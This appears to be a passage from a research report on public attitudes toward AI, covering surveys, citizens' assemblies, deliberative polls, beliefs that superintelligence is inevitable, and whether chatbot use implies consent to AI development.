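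Quinnipiac's poll, which used a random sample, supports the conclusion. Thirty-five percent of Americans were very or somewhat excited about AI, and 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned. At least 15 percent must therefore have been both (35 + 80 − 100), which is more than two in five of those who were excited. Similarly, in Bryson Gillette's survey, at least a third of adults accepted reasons both for and against building superhuman AI.

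Money seems to divide people more than the other subjects do. Among Claude users, the overlap was weakest between people who hoped AI would improve their finances and people who feared it would take their livelihood. Forty-seven percent of entrepreneurs, small business owners and other independent workers said AI had already helped them economically, compared with 14 percent of employees of institutions. If that pattern holds more widely, the people who gain from AI will often not be the ones who fear for their jobs, and a compromise between the two groups will be harder than one between a single person's competing wishes.

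People based some of their worries on experience and others on expectation. Most of those who mentioned unreliability had run into it themselves (29 percent of all interviewees, compared with 8 percent who only expected to). Most of those who mentioned economic displacement expected it but had not seen it (14 percent, compared with 4 percent who had). Fears of future displacement may still prove right, but they could change quickly if the job market did.

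### The public and the people who shape AI

Studies from outside the AI industry found much the same worries. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 American adults describing how they felt about AI, then transcribed and sorted their answers. The largest group, 33 percent, was concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries, which people raised without being given a list, were lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation.

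In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the public with the people who have most influence over AI. They recruited 330 Americans through Prolific to represent the public, matching the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They compared this group with the 100 people on TIME magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI, using the magazine's interviews with them. The list included company founders, academics, artists and political advisers, and 11 percent were billionaires.

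The 330 first wrote down their own hopes and fears. Jobs were again the main theme, with 144 mentions. Other themes included better social services, especially medicine (74), irresponsible use of AI (66), relief from repetitive tasks (65) and misinformation (55). The influencers also talked about jobs most, followed by privacy and the need for regulation. They raised the danger that AI would increase conflict between countries, which was not among the public's main themes.

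Next, participants had to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and say what they wished "we" had spent money on. They saw ten random pairs from a set of 20 hopes and 20 fears that the influencers had expressed, and picked one from each pair. Moreira and colleagues used these choices to rank all 40 from the public's highest priority to its lowest. They then worked out how far down the public's list each group of influencers' favourite subjects came:

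misalignment = Σ(mentions × rank) / Σ(mentions)

Here "mentions" is the number of times the group raised a subject, and "rank" runs from 0 at the top of the public's list to 1 at the bottom. Suppose a group mentioned one subject three times and another once, and the public ranked them at 0.1 and 0.9. The group's score would be (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 4, or 0.3. A group that chose subjects at random would score about 0.5, and lower scores mean closer agreement.

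Influencers under 38 agreed most with the public, followed by academics and non-billionaires. Older influencers agreed least, and agreement was also low among billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley. This is some evidence that the people with the most power over AI have different priorities from the people it affects. The study may understate the difference, because every statement on the list came from an influencer, so the public could not give a high rank to anything the influencers hadn't mentioned.

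Moreira and colleagues go further in their summary, writing that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influencers emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. But loss of control was not among the five main themes in what the public wrote, and magazine interviews can't reveal such a motive. The sample may also be unusual, because women in it were more hopeful about AI than men, whereas in Quinnipiac's random sample 44 percent of women were very concerned, compared with 32 percent of men.

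### What people conclude after hearing evidence

Surveys and interviews show what people think based on what they already know. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a group by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. EPFL held one on AI over two weekends in November 2025 with the University of Geneva and the Swiss association Demoscan.

Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. These volunteers made up 2.5 percent of the people EPFL had written to. Compared with the 734, a larger share had university degrees and a smaller share were on the political right. The organisers weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population, then drew 40 at random. The share with degrees fell from 49 percent of the volunteers to 37.5 percent of the assembly. Weighting couldn't correct for the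 fact that all 40 were interested enough to come.

On the first weekend, participants learned how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. The main speaker on both days was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly. They also heard from two members of the Swiss parliament and a representative of the Swiss organisation CH++. Participants then picked the issues they thought most important, and spent the second weekend drafting proposals and voting on them.

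The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime. In a general message, members said AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, and for everyone to remain free to choose whether to use it.

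By the end, members said on average that they had a more favourable view of AI. The report describes no control group, so the change could have come from something other than the evidence, such as four enjoyable days with other people. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL as one of the possible recipients. They could have reached that view on the merits, but they had heard mostly from an EPFL researcher.

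Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs Deliberative Polls, which separate the effect of deliberation from other influences. A sample of people answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. A control group only answers the two surveys. If support for a rule rose from 40 to 55 percent among the participants and from 40 to 43 percent in the control group, deliberation would account for 12 of the 15 points.

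In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six companies as partners: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofit organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions.

In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants liked the idea of agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. The paper puts this result under the heading of consent, but it is consent in a narrow sense, since a user who can stop an agent from sending a payment still gets no chance to refuse the development of agents.

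Participants in the lab's earlier polls also became more positive about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a forum for Meta on chatbots, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Positive views of AI increased, especially among people who had known little about it. In another poll, participants became more supportive of governments using AI in decisions about parole, refugee placement and help for the unemployed after learning the details. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* concludes that people are open to various uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

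Learning more about AI doesn't always make people more positive about it. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read about severe dangers became less positive about AI's effect on society. The Stanford participants mostly learned about specific uses of AI and possible safeguards. Someone who spends a day on whether a chatbot should remember past conversations has little reason to become more worried about superintelligence, but a day on recursive self-improvement could make them more worried.

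### Whether to build it

The Stanford forums did not ask whether companies should build more capable AI. The guiding questions in November 2025 were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, both of which assume that agents will exist. The lab's other recent forums had similarly practical agendas:

- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, who discussed how proactive and how human-like agents should be.
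- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a forum in October 2025 on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and health care. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, was outside its scope.
- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 Americans who met to discuss wearable AI devices for Meta.

A company that has already decided to build a product gains little from asking people whether it should. It has more reason to ask how to design the product, because the answers may improve it. But the company can't treat those answers as permission to build it, because the participants had no chance to say no.

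The Swiss assembly is stronger evidence, since members chose the issues themselves and could have proposed stopping development. None of their 20 proposals called for a halt or dealt directly with AI becoming uncontrollable, although 63 percent of people in the earlier survey had been very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Members may have thought about the danger and preferred regulation. Or they may not have proposed a halt because they were writing mainly for Swiss politicians and society, and the companies training the most powerful models are mostly elsewhere. An American assembly would have more reason to consider one.

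Some people who run or advise on such forums want them to take on larger questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped check the briefing for the November forum, argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that choices about how much freedom agents have are "being made by default". In 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a plan for including the public.

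In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposed an assembly on the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that its members should represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. According to the essay, companies and countries would all be better off slowing down together, but each is afraid that the others will race ahead. Inspectors could check who is keeping to an agreement, but inspectors hired by the companies and working to limits the companies set are unlikely to reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think all sides would find it easier to believe a body of ordinary people from many countries.

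## The belief that it will be built anyway

Most Americans expect companies to build superintelligence, and many of them would rather the companies didn't. In Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 75 percent of adults expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and 67 percent expected the same of superhuman AI. Only 15 percent expected something to prevent expert-level AI, and 23 percent expected something to prevent superhuman AI. Since 64 percent did not support superhuman AI, at least 31 percent expected it without supporting it (67 + 64 − 100).

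Some of those people may think they will get what they want, for example that proof of safety will come before superhuman AI. But the Future of Life Institute reported that about half of respondents expected expert-level AI to arrive "quickly with minimal safeguards", which was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI. Two-thirds thought advanced AI built without proper safeguards would have at least a 61 percent chance of seriously harming humanity. At least one in six must therefore have expected minimal safeguards and thought serious harm was likely without proper ones.

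Forty-nine percent of respondents thought expert-level AI would exist within two years, and the same share thought superhuman AI would exist within five.

Similar shares of Democrats (65 percent) and Republicans (67 percent) expected superhuman AI. Expectations differed much more by knowledge of AI, which Bryson Gillette measured with a quiz on what AI can already do and by asking people to rate their own knowledge.

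| Group | Expect expert-level AI (%) | Expect superhuman AI (%) | Expect something to prevent superhuman AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75 | 67 | 23 |
| High quiz score | 86 | 77 | 15 |
| Moderate quiz score | 74 | 66 | 24 |
| Low quiz score | 59 | 54 | 31 |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | 71 | 59 | 36 |
| Say they have no knowledge of AI | 65 | 57 | 20 |

Self-described experts and people who claimed no knowledge were about equally likely to expect superhuman AI, but the rest of each group answered differently. About 23 percent of the people who claimed no knowledge weren't sure what would happen. Very few self-described experts were unsure, and more than a third expected something to prevent superhuman AI. They may know of technical obstacles, but this group was also unusually keen on unrestricted development, so some may have been thinking of regulation they didn't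 want.

None of these figures measures perceived inevitability, the belief that companies will build a technology whatever the public wants. Bryson Gillette asked what would happen, not whether anyone could change it. Someone might expect superintelligence because politicians aren't trying to stop it, and still think politicians could stop it. Anyone who thinks superhuman AI is inevitable must also expect it, so the 67 percent who expected it is an upper limit on the share who thought it was inevitable.

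### Doubts about government and about having a say

People who want AI development controlled mostly doubt that the government will do it. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether US government policy would make sure that AI "is used in appropriate ways". Forty-seven percent said it probably would not, 20 percent said it certainly would not, and 6 percent said it certainly would.

Some of this doubt is about who is in power. Eighty percent of Democrats and 76 percent of independents thought policy would fail, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, whose party held the presidency. The Next Web (2026) mentions a similar gap in a Pew survey from March 2025, when 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the country's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who distrusts this administration may think another could regulate AI well. The CBS question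 was also about how people use AI, so the answers are only weak evidence of whether people think a government could stop companies from building it.

In the same poll, 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, and 71 percent thought they were doing it to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49 percent must have believed both.

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. In an online survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked what stopped people from having a say in community decisions, and 48.7 percent said one of the main reasons was that their view would not change anything. The question was about community decisions in general, such as how to spend local taxes, and people could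 feel powerless in their town but not about AI, or the reverse. The sample came from Prolific, and 67 percent of participants were under 35, so the figure doesn't represent the world's population.

Feeling powerless doesn't always stop people from taking part. In CIP's survey, 77.2 percent said they would be more likely to join in a community decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. At least a quarter of participants must have said both this and that their view would change nothing.

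Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46 percent of 1,787 readers polled wanted AI development stopped immediately. That figure can easily mislead, because these readers chose to answer a question about whether AI threatens humanity, and somebody who found the subject silly would probably have closed the page. The usual margin of error, 2.3 points here, would apply only to a random sample. Members of opt-in panels also choose to take part, but they sign up before they know what the next survey is about. The article's claim that readers think it is too late to stop AI has even weaker support, because it comes from the comments rather than the poll.

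### How the belief might keep people quiet

Suppose a voter wants superintelligence delayed. She reads that OpenAI and Meta are both trying to build it, and that officials in Washington fear China will build it first. She concludes that if one company or country stopped, another would carry on, so writing to her senator seems pointless. Her senator therefore never learns that she wants a delay. If enough voters do the same, the senator may decide that nobody minds and do nothing, which the voters will take as proof that they were right.

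Some evidence supports the first step. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's description of a competitive race.

The second step, from seeing a race to thinking that nobody can stop, is more doubtful. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. If these voters see a race, they don't take it as a reason to do without rules, though they might still doubt that the rules will ever pass.

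The most important step in the argument is the claim that people who expect to have no effect then object less. The best evidence on this comes from a different subject.

### Resignation about privacy

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call this digital resignation, consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

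Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, measured how common resignation is in a probability sample of 2,014 American adults, with funding from an unrestricted Facebook grant. They scattered two statements among ten others so that respondents would not notice the connection. Ninety-one percent agreed that they want control over what marketers can learn about them, and 79 percent agreed that they have come to believe they have little control. Turow and colleagues counted the 74 percent who agreed with both as resigned. The figure was 58 percent in 2015, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*.

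The survey also offered people an imaginary deal in which a supermarket would give them discounts in return for personal information. Forty-seven percent accepted, and 81 percent of those who did were resigned. From these figures one can work out how often each group took the deal:

resigned: 0.81 × 47 ÷ 74 = about 51 percent

not resigned: 0.19 × 47 ÷ 26 = about 34 percent

Resigned people were noticeably more likely to give up their data, as the mechanism predicts. The comparison can't show that resignation was the cause, since resigned people also tended to be older, richer and better educated. Many people who weren't resigned also took the discount.

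"Resigned" may also be too strong a word for some of the 74 percent. Fifty-three percent of the sample disagreed that trying to protect their data makes no difference, so at least 27 percent of Americans were "resigned" by this measure but still thought it was worth trying.

Seventy-nine percent of respondents said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information, so at least 53 percent were resigned and still wanted Congress to act. A person can reasonably think that changing her own phone settings is useless but that a law would work. If attitudes to AI are similar, believing that it will be built anyway might discourage people from boycotting a chatbot without reducing their support for regulation.

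Neither resignation about personal data nor pessimism about stopping AI seems to come from ignorance of the subject. Eighty-four percent of people with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned about their data, compared with 70 percent of those with a high school education or less. Bryson Gillette's high scorers were likewise the most likely to expect superhuman AI.

### Studies of AI

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) extends the idea to AI. Its concept of "AI resignation" comes from workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German school students aged 15 to 18, many of whom felt that they had little influence over the future. One student had always wanted to become an architect but was no longer sure, because AI would probably soon be able to do the job. Siebold and colleagues argue that resignation also strengthens the belief behind it, because people who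 keep using systems they distrust make AI look even more unavoidable.

The workshops show that some teenagers feel this way, but not how many, or whether the feeling makes them object less. Siebold and colleagues also cite surveys showing that young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations were.

People might also object less because they come to like what they expect. *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* describes an experiment with 288 people before the 2000 US presidential election. The researchers varied how likely each candidate seemed to win, and people found an outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely, but only if they were personally invested in it. *Inaugurating Rationalization* adds that the effect grows once a change is in force, as happened when San Francisco banned plastic water bottles. In seven more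 recent experiments described by Bocconi University, people came to like outcomes that others had imposed on them, but only after accepting those outcomes.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German study, found no sign of this with AI. Its 1,100 participants each rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as raising living standards or seeing humans as a threat. They rated how likely, risky and useful each outcome was, and how good or bad it was overall. Perceived risks and benefits accounted for 96.4 percent of the variation in the overall ratings, and perceived likelihood had no significant relation to those ratings.

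That analysis compared average ratings of different statements, so it could miss a change within a person. Someone who became convinced that AI would take over medical care might start to like the idea, even if the statements rated most likely weren't the most popular. The earlier experiments also suggest that attitudes change more after an event than in anticipation of it, so opposition to superintelligence could soften once it exists, even if expecting it has little effect.

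The political scientists Menon and Zhang came closer to testing cause and effect with an experiment that gave people different forecasts of when AI would arrive. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that even those who heard it could happen soon were not very worried about their jobs. But forecasting that AI will arrive soon is different from claiming that nobody can stop it. A better test of the effect of believing that AI can't be stopped would tell a random half of participants about technologies that governments had successfully restricted, then offer everyone the chance to write to their representative.

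### Expecting it and still objecting

Bryson Gillette's survey provides the strongest evidence that believing more capable AI is inevitable does not make Americans give up their opinions about it. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 67 percent expected superhuman AI, so at least 40 percent held both views. High scorers on the quiz were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and the least likely to be bought in to it. At least 49 percent of them expected it and were not bought in (77 + 72 − 100).

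These results rule out the idea that nearly everyone who expects superintelligence stops objecting to it. A smaller effect is still possible, because high scorers might have objected even more if they had thought they could prevent it. Expressing support for regulation in a poll also takes only a few seconds, so the 73 percent would still have included the voter who didn't write to her senator.

The belief might also change what people ask for. People who think superintelligence is coming anyway have little reason to demand that companies stop, though they may still want rules for it. The survey offers weak support for this. An "immediate pause" was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a degree, people with household incomes under $50,000, low scorers, and people who said they knew nothing about AI. All five groups were less likely than average to expect superhuman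 AI. High scorers preferred regulation like that for medicines.

This is only weak evidence, though. For women the difference in expectations was only one point, and Democrats were also less likely than average to expect superhuman AI but didn't have a pause in their top three. Rankings can also mislead, since high scorers may have supported a pause just as much but liked other approaches even more.

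### A useful story or a realistic forecast

Some scholars think inevitability is mainly a story that helps developers. The clearest evidence comes from the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable, and that senators adopted the idea. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." A member of Congress who doesn't expect a pause has little reason to propose one, which makes a pause less likely.

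*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds the same theme in the writing of AI executives. One text presents AI as the natural result of thousands of years of progress, with each advance "compounding" the last, and then promises prosperity for everyone. Readers who accept this account may see people who call for caution as opponents of progress. The race with China can be used in a similar way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes policy researcher Samm Sacks on Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article accepts that some who warn about the race are sincere, but says others want government contracts or looser rules.

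Developers could benefit from the story even if it were true, so showing who gains from it doesn't settle whether it is true. Studies of speeches and essays also don't measure how many people believe them. The companies' opponents tell versions of the story too. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that people who warn of extinction, people who want faster development and some critics of the industry all describe AI's path as fixed in advance, and that this narrows the range of policies people take seriously.

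This belief may be a realistic forecast, given what has already happened. Several companies are working on superintelligence, their models have improved quickly, and OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher. No law has stopped them. Even people who had never heard an executive's speech could predict from these facts that development would continue, and those who knew most about AI's current abilities were the most likely to predict it.

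People can make this forecast without accepting technological determinism, the stronger theory that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits the theory with drawing attention to real limits, such as the energy that AI systems need, and to probable paths of development. The paper's main criticism is that the theory understates how much institutions and interests shape technology. Voters' beliefs affect laws, though not how much energy AI systems need.

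The two views can both be right, because believing the forecast can help make it come true. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that believing AI will transform society puts pressure on companies and countries to get there first. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway has a reason to hurry, and when its rivals see it hurrying, they have a reason to hurry too. How far that competition prevents a halt is a separate question.

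## Using AI while doubting it

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them have doubts about it. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49 percent of American adults in Pew's February 2026 survey said they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. Sixty-three percent of the same sample said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12 percent of adults held this view and used chatbots (49 + 63 − 100). Among adults under 30, this overlap was at least 27 percent.

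### How much people use it

AI use at work has grown steadily. In August 2025, 45 percent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 10 percent used it daily, according to Kemp's Gallup article *AI Use at Work Rises*. By February 2026, the figures were 50 and 13 percent, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November 2026, reports 53 and 16 percent.

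The 53 percent includes people who use a chatbot only twice a year. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a different survey, in which 45.2 percent of employed adults under 65 used generative AI for work in May 2026. This use accounted for only 6.3 percent of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2 percent of working hours.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability panel, the share of adults using AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in February and March to 16 percent in June and July. Students and teachers may have needed it less during the summer holidays.

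### Use and worry in the same people

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 American adults that Rutgers researchers led in July 2026. Seventy-two percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024, and 27 percent used AI every day. Forty-eight percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of all adults. About 13 percent of adults were both daily users and worried (48 percent of 27 percent). As use grew, the share of adults who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent.

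Fifty-nine percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Majorities of both Democrats (62 percent) and Republicans (57 percent) chose strict regulation, even though the parties had traded positions on whether AI would act in the public interest. Democrats had more confidence than Republicans that it would in late 2024 (56 to 45 percent), but Republicans had more by the summer of 2026 (56 to 44 percent).

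Rutgers used an online sample that was not randomly selected. This could inflate its figures for AI use, but is less likely to explain why daily users were about as worried as everyone else.

British users have similarly mixed feelings. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent of respondents agreed they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, and 70 percent agreed they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47 percent agreed with both. Some of them may tend to agree with most statements, but when respondents were asked to weigh benefits against harms on a scale from 0 to 100, their average answer was 57, only slightly on the side of benefits.

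Annenberg's survey is better for comparing users with non-users because it used a probability sample. It classed people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it less. The table shows the results from June and July 2026.

| | Non-users (%) | Light users (%) | Heavy users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative | 54 | 40 | 29 |
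| Expect AI's effect on the US to be positive | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI than non-users, but nearly as keen on regulation. The 8-point gap on regulation could be due to chance, since there were only 253 non-users. Among heavy users, 63 percent thought the government had done too little and 29 percent expected AI to be bad for the country, so at least 34 percent held the first view but not the second.

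Heavy users weren't clearly less worried about their own jobs either. Among working respondents in the spring wave, about 42 percent of heavy users feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 38 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. These differences are too small to mean much.

Anthropic looked at even heavier users in its Public Record survey from late 2025. About 6 percent of Americans were what it calls "integrated users", people who used AI both for work and for personal purposes, at least once a day each. The 2,717 integrated users in the survey were less worried than the general public about all 20 harms on Anthropic's list, trusted every institution more, including AI companies, and were "markedly less inclined" to want AI development slowed or stopped. But 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared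 with 71 percent of all respondents. Their preferences for government action in particular areas, such as privacy, were also almost the same as everyone else's.

Very heavy users view pace differently from other people, and a developer could fairly cite that as evidence that its keenest customers want it to carry on. But those customers also want somebody to supervise it. Similarly, frequent users in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey supported regulation but were more open than others to involving technology companies.

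### A poll with a sharper divide

One poll suggests that heavy AI users think very differently from the wider public about who should be in charge of AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes an online survey that the polling firm Morning Consult ran in May. On nearly every question, the 18 percent of adults who used AI several times a day differed from the public as a whole by 20 to 40 points. When asked whose judgement they trusted more on regulating AI, 44 percent of these users chose the head of an AI company and 34 percent chose their member of Congress. Among the public as a whole, 26 percent chose the company head and 34 percent chose their member of Congress.

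Congress got 34 percent in both groups, though, so heavy users didn't trust it less than other people did. They were more likely to have an opinion (about 22 percent weren't sure, compared with 40 percent of the public), and the extra opinions favoured the companies.

The results on data centres are harder to explain. Two-thirds of the heavy users in this poll supported having one locally, compared with only 17 percent of Annenberg's. Annenberg's group was about twice as large, so it included people who use AI less, and its survey let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Neither difference seems large enough to account for a gap of about 50 points. Heavy users who answer online surveys for rewards may differ from other heavy users. The Washington AI Network also released its results on the day of a gala that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia helped sponsor. That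 is a reason to prefer Annenberg's probability sample where the two disagree, though it doesn't make the network's figures wrong.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

Heavy users could be more hopeful because using AI has reassured them, or they could use it more because they were already hopeful, which is called selection. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which analyses the link between use and attitudes in a Pew survey, points out that a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

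There is clear evidence that AI users are partly self-selected. In Anthropic's survey, nearly two-thirds of integrated users said they try new technology before most people or adopt it early once they see its potential, compared with 30 percent of the public. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already. That advantage could also make them hopeful. Anthropic found that 54 percent of people who use AI at work every day worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 70 percent of people who don't use it at all. Hands-on experience may explain this gap by teaching people useful skills or showing them what AI can't do, but having a secure job to start with could produce the same gap.

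People who dislike AI may also give it up. Between Annenberg's two waves, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Over the same months, the gap in pessimism between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 to 25 points, while pessimism in the whole sample hardly changed. This would happen if disappointed users had stopped using AI, but with groups this small the wider gap could be due to chance.

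Experiments can give better evidence, because the researchers decide who uses AI. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 British adults of working age in July 2023. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society. They were also less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use.

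The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, so the difference can't be explained by who chooses to use it. Using it can therefore soften opinion, at least for a while. But the researchers asked for people's views in the same session, which typically lasted 28 minutes, so the effect may have worn off by the following week. Everyone in the study also had a ChatGPT account beforehand, so the result may not hold for people who have been avoiding chatbots. The ChatGPT group had also moved to the left on social policy. Haslberger and colleagues think people may have expected to gain from AI themselves while becoming more concerned about those who would lose.

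Two other experiments found narrower effects or none. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. The conversation made people less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not in more speculative ones, and it didn't make them more hopeful about what AI could do for society. Superintelligence is highly speculative, so this result suggests that a short conversation with a chatbot would do little to change views on it.

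King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. Some got their tasks from a human manager and others from an algorithm. Getting tasks from an algorithm had little effect on workers' views on governments using AI to make decisions, but reading factual information about AI changed those views significantly. Being managed by an algorithm is not much like using a chatbot, so the study is only indirect evidence about ordinary use.

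### Why national trends can't settle it

It might seem that if use softened opinion, Americans would have become noticeably more positive as chatbots spread. They haven't, but the test is weak. Suppose that using AI caused the whole 25-point gap in pessimism between Annenberg's non-users and heavy users, and that everyone who took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026 became a heavy user. In Pew's surveys that was about 16 percent of adults, so national pessimism would fall by

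0.16 × 25 = 4 points

A few months of bad news about jobs could easily cancel that out. NORC's figures are even less help, because the public's expectations barely changed between August and November 2025, but the share of adults who never used AI fell by only 4 points.

Comparing groups shows that chatbot use is not the main influence on people's views about how fast AI is advancing. In Pew's survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over, but between 61 and 65 percent of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. Women were almost as likely as men to use chatbots (47 percent to 50), after being 11 points behind two years earlier, but they were still more likely to say AI was advancing too quickly (68 percent to 58).

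The best evidence would come from giving a random group of non-users free access and some training, then asking them about AI several months later. Researchers could also compare workers whose employers require AI with similar workers elsewhere, because the first group didn't choose to start using it. Following the same people over time would be cheaper. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its waves, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between became more positive than those who didn't. Its report gives the overall change in answers but doesn't make that comparison.

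### The argument that use is consent

Some defenders of AI companies argue that the public has already consented by using the products. Nobody forces people to open a chatbot at home, and those who do spend time, and sometimes a monthly fee, on it. Economists call the preferences shown by such choices revealed preferences, and often trust them more than what people say they want. A traveller may tell a pollster that she hates a budget airline and then book with it again because the low fare matters more to her than the cramped seat.

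Answering a poll requires almost nothing of people, and their answers can depend heavily on the question. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the AI Policy Institute changed the alternative it offered voters. People's behaviour also suggests that they trust AI more than they report. In the Washington AI Network poll, only 16 percent of Americans said they trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, but about one in four had acted on an AI's answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

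The argument is right about today's products. Pew found that half of adults use chatbots, and that 30 percent say chatbots make them more productive while 5 percent say the opposite. Withdrawing chatbots would therefore take away something that many people value. A poll showing general unease about AI isn't good evidence that people want them withdrawn.

### What a choice of chatbot leaves out

A person's choice shows only what they prefer among the options they had. Somebody who opens a chatbot has chosen to use it, but this doesn't show that she wants a future with superintelligence, because no product lets her choose between that future and one without it. Subscription fees may help pay for more capable models, but contributing to something isn't the same as authorising it. Similarly, a rail passenger's fare may help pay for a new line through her village without her having agreed to the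 line.

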